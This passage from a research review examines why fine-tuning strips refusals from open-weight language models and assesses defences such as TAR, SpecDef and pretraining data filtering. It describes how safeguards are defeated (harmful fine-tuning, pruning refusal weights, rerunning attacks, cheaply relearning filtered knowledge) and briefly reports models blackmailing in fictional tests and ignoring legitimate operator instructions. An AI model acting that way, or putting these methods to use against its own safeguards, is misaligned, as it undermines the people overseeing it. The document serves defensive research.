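Hossain and colleagues picked the most damaging version for harmless fine-tuning too, so 0.35 is close to the worst result it produced in their search, and a typical user would probably do less damage. The worst case is the right one to look at for malicious changes, since an attacker can keep trying.

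Larger models did no better in a preliminary test with one kind of harmful training. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions do not consistently show that more safety training makes a model harder to tamper with. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models usually ended up less harmful. Qwen3-4B's harmfulness averaged 0.76 across the malicious changes, compared with 0.84 for its base model. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models ended up more harmful than their base models, clearly for the smallest model and only slightly for the larger ones.

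Much of this may have little to do with safeguards. The score combines willingness to answer harmful requests with ability to answer them, so a model can look safer just because it is bad at following instructions. After tampering, the post-trained Llama models refused about as often as their base models but gave better answers to harmful requests, which raised their scores. The post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often and gave worse answers. Before any tampering, Mistral's 7-billion-weight base model scored 0.31 and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.64, probably because the base model is worse at following instructions.

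TamperBench's results cover only refusals, not safeguards that remove the dangerous knowledge itself, such as Shilov and colleagues' deletion of biology.

### Are refusals only a few words deep?

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed one reason why refusals are so fragile. They argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of their harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once an answer has begun that way, even a model without safety training tends to continue harmlessly. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% to 16.4% when the researchers began its answers with a short refusal.

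They then compared the trained and base models token by token on harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p log(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. Suppose that the trained model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and the base model 10% of the time. Counting only "refusal" and "anything else", D is about 2.2. If the two models later give the same continuation probabilities of 50% and 52%, D is only about 0.0008. In real models, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than afterwards.

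The training data make this shortcut likely. People who write example answers rarely start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces any other opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the probabilities of the first tokens changed more than those of later tokens, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few steps.

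Later work supports this account of ordinary safety training but shows that it doesn't hold for every training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged method that suppressed unsafe tokens throughout the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the suppression was about 2.7 times as strong as with the standard method. This was measured before any later fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the deeper suppression would survive it.

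*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signs that a model recognises harm grow clearer as a harmful answer continues, although they appear mainly at the special tokens that introduce the assistant's turn. The model therefore seems to act on this recognition in the first few tokens of its answer, which would explain why changing them has such a large effect.

### Does a small part of the network hold the safeguard?

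A second explanation is that refusals depend on very few weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a set of about 3% of the weights in two Llama-2 chat models that mattered for refusing but not for general ability. Removing these weights raised the models' compliance with harmful test requests from 0% to more than 90% and hardly reduced their general ability.

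Wei and colleagues froze the weights that a model needs to refuse requests, but this helped only against minor changes. Fine-tuning can therefore break refusals even when those weights stay intact.

Suppose a network refuses when its refusal signal r is larger than its compliance signal c, and that r = 3 and c = 1 for some harmful request. Even if someone freezes every weight that affects r, fine-tuning can raise c to 4, and the network will then comply.

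Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed something very similar in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They converted a model's internal values at each layer into scores for words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

Guo and colleagues also tested an older theory that the damage comes from a few unusual training examples whose gradients conflict with the safety training. They fine-tuned on the examples with the most conflict, on those with the least, and on a random selection. All three did comparable damage, so conflicting examples can't be the main cause. This is consistent with the finding that maths data are usually safer than general instructions, because the three selections can differ in conflict and still teach the same habit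 of answering.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that safety has a separate place in a model's weights. They compared the weights before and after safety training and found the directions in which they had changed most. In five Llama and Qwen models, harmful fine-tuning moved the weights along these directions no more than useful fine-tuning did, which suggests that the directions are not specific to safety. Keeping only the part of a fine-tuning update along these directions made both useful and harmful training more effective. Removing that part from an update learned on mixed data reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability.

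These findings conflict less than they seem to. Wei and colleagues selected weights because general ability didn't depend on them, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues examined the main directions of change, which are likely to affect everything the model does. Both results count against protecting a safeguard by blocking changes to part of the network. Protecting the weights Wei and colleagues selected isn't enough, and protecting the directions Ponkshe and colleagues examined would also restrict what the user wants to train.

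### Does fine-tuning erase the safeguard or hide it?

The third explanation concerns fine-tuning in general. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied networks on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying abilities and usually added a thin "wrapper" that made an ability seem lost. Further training on a related task restored the ability within a few steps. On this view, a model can still give harmful help after safety training, and later fine-tuning only has to remove the wrapper.

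The same reasoning suggests that harmless fine-tuning may hide a safeguard without erasing it. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal values. In each original model, they trained a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions, at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer. The table gives the gap between the probe's average scores for the two kinds of request, divided by their spread, as a multiple of its value in the original model:

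| Where the probe reads | Refusal kept (median) | Refusal weakened (median) |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Just before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |

Even the models that helped with most harmful requests still distinguished them from harmless ones at the end of the request. The distinction faded just before the answer, where the model computes its first token, and it faded more in models whose refusals had weakened more (rank correlation −0.87). In the weakened models, the original cut-off missed a median of 39% of harmful requests just before the answer, but at most 3% at the end of the request.

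Fine-tuning disturbs that last position even where refusal holds. A probe for whether the request was long, which is irrelevant to refusal, also got worse there, falling to 0.72 of its original value where refusal held and 0.58 where it weakened. The harmfulness probe followed the refusals much more closely. But a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use the same signal to decide whether to refuse.

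It is less clear where in the network the change happens. Guo and colleagues place it in the final layers, partly because copying internal values between the original and fine-tuned models had the largest effect there. This test favours late layers because their values already include everything the earlier layers have contributed to the next token. Cao and colleagues could see the change by halfway through the network in five of the eight models they examined.

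The wrapper explanation is the best supported of the three, and it is compatible with much of the other two. It also fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a few safety examples restored refusals, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn what counts as harmful. And a fixed refusal-style opening could halve the rate of harmful answers without further training.

It doesn't explain why one wrapper lasts longer than another. One suggestion is "elasticity", a pull back towards the behaviour learned in pre-training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) attributes this pull to the far greater amount of pre-training data. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because two models with the same safety score can become unsafe at different rates depending on their earlier training. In its theory, the pull is stronger when the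 safety data are narrow, so safeguards trained on more varied data should last longer.

*Alignment Inertia* (2026), however, reports that models kept making some decisions even when a legitimate operator instructed them otherwise, and that fine-tuning with adapters sometimes made this worse. Safety training can thus fail to withstand later training, but it can also prevent a model from following an instruction that it should follow.

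### Training whose effects last longer

If behaviour from pre-training is harder to dislodge, developers could try to instil good behaviour at that stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion weights on extra synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. This lowered the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

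Anthropic similarly trained models on documents about its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that this reduced the rate of blackmail in fictional test scenarios from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, they gave several versions of a small Claude model further reinforcement learning, and the versions trained on constitution documents kept their advantage. But they chose reinforcement learning environments that rewarded harmlessness, the behaviour whose persistence they were measuring, so the result is little evidence about fine-tuning unrelated to harmlessness.

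OpenAI researchers ran a harsher test. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), trained a model with reinforcement learning in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice and did the same to a version from before the reinforcement learning. All scores fell, and the table shows by how much:

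| Test (scores from 0 to 1) | Earlier version | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the one with trait training. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The earlier version had received no reinforcement learning, so a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. They also didn't test whether someone could train the model to comply with harmful requests in general, which is the goal of most of TamperBench's malicious changes.

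Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing neglect in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person reflections on a set of values into about 10% of the pre-training documents of a model with 3 billion weights. For comparison, they trained other models with the reflections added only near the end of pre-training, or not at all. All the models then received the same safety training, followed by training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material.

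The chemistry training weakened the values of every model, but the models that had seen the reflections from the start still followed those values best. Direct harmful requests also succeeded more often, rising from about 2% of the time to between 20% and 60%, and early exposure to the values gave no clear protection. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers measured values by the probabilities that a model gave to fixed options, and refusals by what it wrote. Still, they suggest that a model's preferences can survive later training that weakens its refusals.

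Minder and colleagues prevented the loss by mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data, which kept the success rate at about 2% in every model. A similar approach had worked less well in 2023, when Qi and colleagues added up to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca. The share of worst-scoring answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still far above the original 5.5%. The results may differ because Qi and colleagues took their safety examples from another group's dataset, whereas Minder and colleagues reused the ones that had taught their models to refuse.

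## Can a model be built so that fine-tuning does not undo its safeguards?

Fine-tuning often undoes ordinary safety training, so some researchers design models from the start to keep their safeguards. One approach is to train the model against simulated fine-tuning, in the hope that its safe behaviour will survive real fine-tuning. Another is to make any further training slow or unstable. A third is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that later fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to recover.

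What counts as success depends on who does the fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) distinguishes average-case safety, meaning that ordinary users don't remove a safeguard by accident, from worst-case security, meaning that no adversary can remove it on purpose. The paper compares security claims to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

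### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and runs one training loop inside another:

1. In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. In the outer loop, it measures how well the safeguard held in the copy, changes the original weights in the direction that should make it hold better, and starts again with a new copy.

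The outer loop minimises

λ₁ · L_safe(θ + d) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ),

averaged over several kinds of simulated attack. Here θ stands for the original weights and d for the change that the attack makes to them. L_safe is low when the safeguard holds, L_keep is low when the model stays good at everything else, and the two λs set the balance.

The change d depends on θ, so computing the exact gradient would require tracing the effect of every weight through all 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues avoid this by treating d as fixed. They compute the gradient of L_safe at θ + d and apply it to θ. For example, if the attack moves a weight from 1 to 1.3 and the gradient at 1.3 is 2, a step of size 0.1 changes the original weight from 1 to 0.8. TAR resembles meta-learning with the aim reversed, since the goal is to find starting weights from which a network learns harmful tasks badly.

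The choice of L_safe mattered a lot. When the outer loop rewarded higher attacker error, the error rose sharply in the first few simulated steps and then fell again, so the attack still worked. For dangerous knowledge, it worked better to reward uncertainty, which pushes the tampered copy to spread its predictions over many possible next words.

They applied 750 outer steps to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions whose subject matter serves as a stand-in for weapons expertise. Guessing scores 25%. The results after fine-tuning are averages over as many as 26 attacks:

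| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before fine-tuning | TAR, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

With RMU, the unlearning method that Shilov and colleagues used for comparison, accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

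### What happened when others repeated the tests

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version claims resistance to hundreds. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original biosecurity tests on the published model, using the original code and five random seeds for each. In all three, the best run exceeded 60% accuracy, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The original figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they may have been accurate as single results. But an attacker can run the same training several times and keep the best model.

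Averaging over attacks hides the same problem. If 25 attacks leave a model at 25% and one raises it to 65%, the average is only 26.5%, even though the safeguard has failed. Many of the attacks were also similar. In the version Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings.

The knowledge also seems to have stayed in the model. An early TAR model scored at chance on the standard test, but its accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning when the researchers put the questions in a chat format and read the answers from its full replies. A later TAR model did not have this weakness, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

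Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works partly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which would explain why its success depended so much on the training settings. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence when they tested a TAR model at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, the model still scored 31% on the biology questions after 510 steps, but at each of the others it reached about 60% within roughly 130 steps on average.

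### Making fine-tuning slow

If instability protects a model, a designer could try to create it deliberately. Rosati and colleagues call this convergence-rate control and base it on the curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves sharply, a long step overshoots, so training needs shorter steps and usually more of them.

Let L be the largest curvature and D the distance from the starting weights to a solution. Standard theory guarantees that gradient descent with a suitable step size can bring the gradient below a small number ε within

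(LD/ε)²

steps. For a bowl-shaped loss, a faster method due to Nesterov can bring the loss within ε of its minimum in about √(2LD²/ε) steps. Multiplying L by 10,000 therefore multiplies the first number by 100 million and the second by 100. These are worst-case guarantees, so a particular training run may slow down much less. The designer could also try to increase D, but a pre-trained model usually starts close to a good solution for a new task, and earlier attempts to move it further away have not worked well.

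To control L, Rosati and colleagues use the singular values of the weight matrices. A matrix stretches or shrinks its input by different factors in different perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. In a layered network, the second derivatives for the weights of two layers can contain the weights of a layer between them. The largest curvature is therefore at least

σ(A) · σ₁(W) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂,

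where σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of a weight matrix W, and σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other factors in the second derivative. The cosines measure how well the stretched directions line up. If the other terms stay fixed and above zero, a designer can raise this lower limit as far as they like by increasing σ₁(W). If the directions are perpendicular, the limit is zero and guarantees nothing, so it helps to increase several singular values in several layers.

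The model f = wx, with w = 1, x = 1 and the loss (f − y)²/2, has curvature x² = 1, so gradient descent is stable with any step size below 2. By the rescaling symmetry from earlier, we can replace w with the product ab, where b = 100w = 100 and a = 1/100, and the output abx still equals x. The curvature is now a²x² = 0.0001 for b and b²x² = 10,000 for a, so near the solution the step size must be below about 0.0002.

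The replacement alone doesn't make this one-weight model slower to train. The gradient for a contains a factor of 100, and a change in a affects the output 100 times as strongly, so a step size of 0.0001 initially changes the output about as much as a step size of 1 did before. But the smaller step size slows training in the rest of the network. If the network also contains an ordinary weight with a curvature of 1, a step size of 0.5 would halve that weight's error in one step, while a step size of 0.0001 would take about 6,900 steps.

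Adam has a different problem because its first step changes each weight by about the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, that step changes a by 0.00001 and the output by 0.001, a hundred times as much as the same change to w would. The user can lower the learning rate, but Rosati and colleagues report that many language models fail to learn at rates below about 0.000001. If training is already unstable at that rate, the user has no workable learning rate.

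### A lock on all further training

Their method, SpecDef, does the same with matrices. In most of the experiments, it multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers and added a layer after each to cancel the effect. It needs no training and takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on four standard tests changed by at most one point.

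Rosati and colleagues' main experiment used an 8-billion-weight Llama model from which another method had removed the knowledge tested by the WMDP biology questions. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning brought the model above 60% on those questions in an average of 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a SpecDef multiplier of 10,000, every run broke down at all five learning rates, meaning the model's perplexity doubled. The same multiplier also stopped adapter training on the 20-billion-weight model, which a multiplier of 1,000 had not done. Three optimisers better suited to uneven curvature also failed when the multiplier was large enough.

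SpecDef can speed up harmful training if its multiplier is too small, as the calculation for Adam suggests. In a test with harmful conversations, only a multiplier of one million made every run break down. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, runs took an average of 33 steps to reach 60% harmfulness or break down, compared with 293 without SpecDef.

In these experiments, a broken model counts as a successful defence. That is reasonable if the only concern is misuse, but SpecDef blocks training on all data, including a hospital's radiology reports or a company's customer emails. People download open-weight models largely to adapt them, so a model locked in this way loses much of its value. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might slow training only on particular kinds of data.

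They also prove that an adversary who understands such methods can restore fast training with an overhead that grows linearly with the size of the model. They therefore see convergence-rate control as a way to prevent accidents and deter people with few resources, but say it cannot guarantee protection against determined attackers.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Both TAR and SpecDef start with a finished model, which may still contain the knowledge that the developer wants to control. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead filtered the training data so that their models would never learn it. Their full filter has two stages:

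1. A program searches each document for terms from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. About 92% of the pre-training documents passed at this stage.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that seem to contain dangerous knowledge.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

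The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the subject filtered out of their training data. This was more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards the researchers added after pre-training. The resistance is still modest in absolute terms, since 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of the amount used to train each model.

When Rosati and colleagues retested a strictly filtered model, it passed 60% on the biology questions after about 130 steps at their highest learning rate. At a lower learning rate, it had reached only 48% after 510 steps. Differences between the tests may explain part of the discrepancy. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Still, the retest is a good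 reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, filtered models did well on questions about the subject that had been filtered out. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this ability. None of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and information in the prompt.

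Filtering also does not seem to work well for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without knowing any particular fact. This explanation fits the evidence so far, but they offer it as speculation.

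### How much does it cost to put the knowledge back?

A large gap in a model's knowledge can be filled with surprisingly little training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

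Yet restoring the medical knowledge took only about 13 times as many tokens as it did after RMU. For document filtering, the ratio was 1.5, far below the advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found over other safeguards, though the subjects, models and tests all differed. Filtering leaves grammar, general science and much else that helps a model learn medicine, which may be why it relearns the subject so quickly.

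In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The larger models lost more of their ability to make predictions about viral proteins and kept almost all of their ability with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed data then restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even for the largest model.

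Larger models needed more computation to recover, with the amount rising at least ninefold between 150 million and 650 million weights and three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues found that the tokens needed also grew as a share of the pre-training data, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank as models grew. One likely reason is that the protein models all trained on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

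Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in the 6.9-billion-weight language models would also cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data. Getting the data may be the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and that material on real weapons should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. This argument is weaker for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public.

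### When nobody means to remove the safeguard

Fine-tuning on harmless data shows most clearly what each approach protects. TAR protects a behaviour, namely poor performance on certain questions. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on data that TAR's designers had classed as harmless, its accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely recovered. They saw the same pattern with RepNoise, which turns a model's internal representations of harmful material into noise. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions.

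SpecDef limits how fast a model can learn. A user who fine-tunes the model with ordinary settings will probably break it, rather than remove the safeguard without noticing. This is an improvement for a developer worried about careless users, because users will notice a broken model long before a missing refusal.

Filtering keeps certain facts out of a model, and fine-tuning on harmless data usually can't supply them. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia articles and found no improvement on the biology questions, while circuit breaking quickly lost its effect. But related data can restore some of what filtering removed. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score.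 The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and remained ahead.

A developer may also want a filtered model to refuse questions about the missing subject instead of making up answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen the medical words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Because these refusals are learned, later fine-tuning could weaken them as it does in other models, and the user would then get an answer from a model that knows little about the subject.
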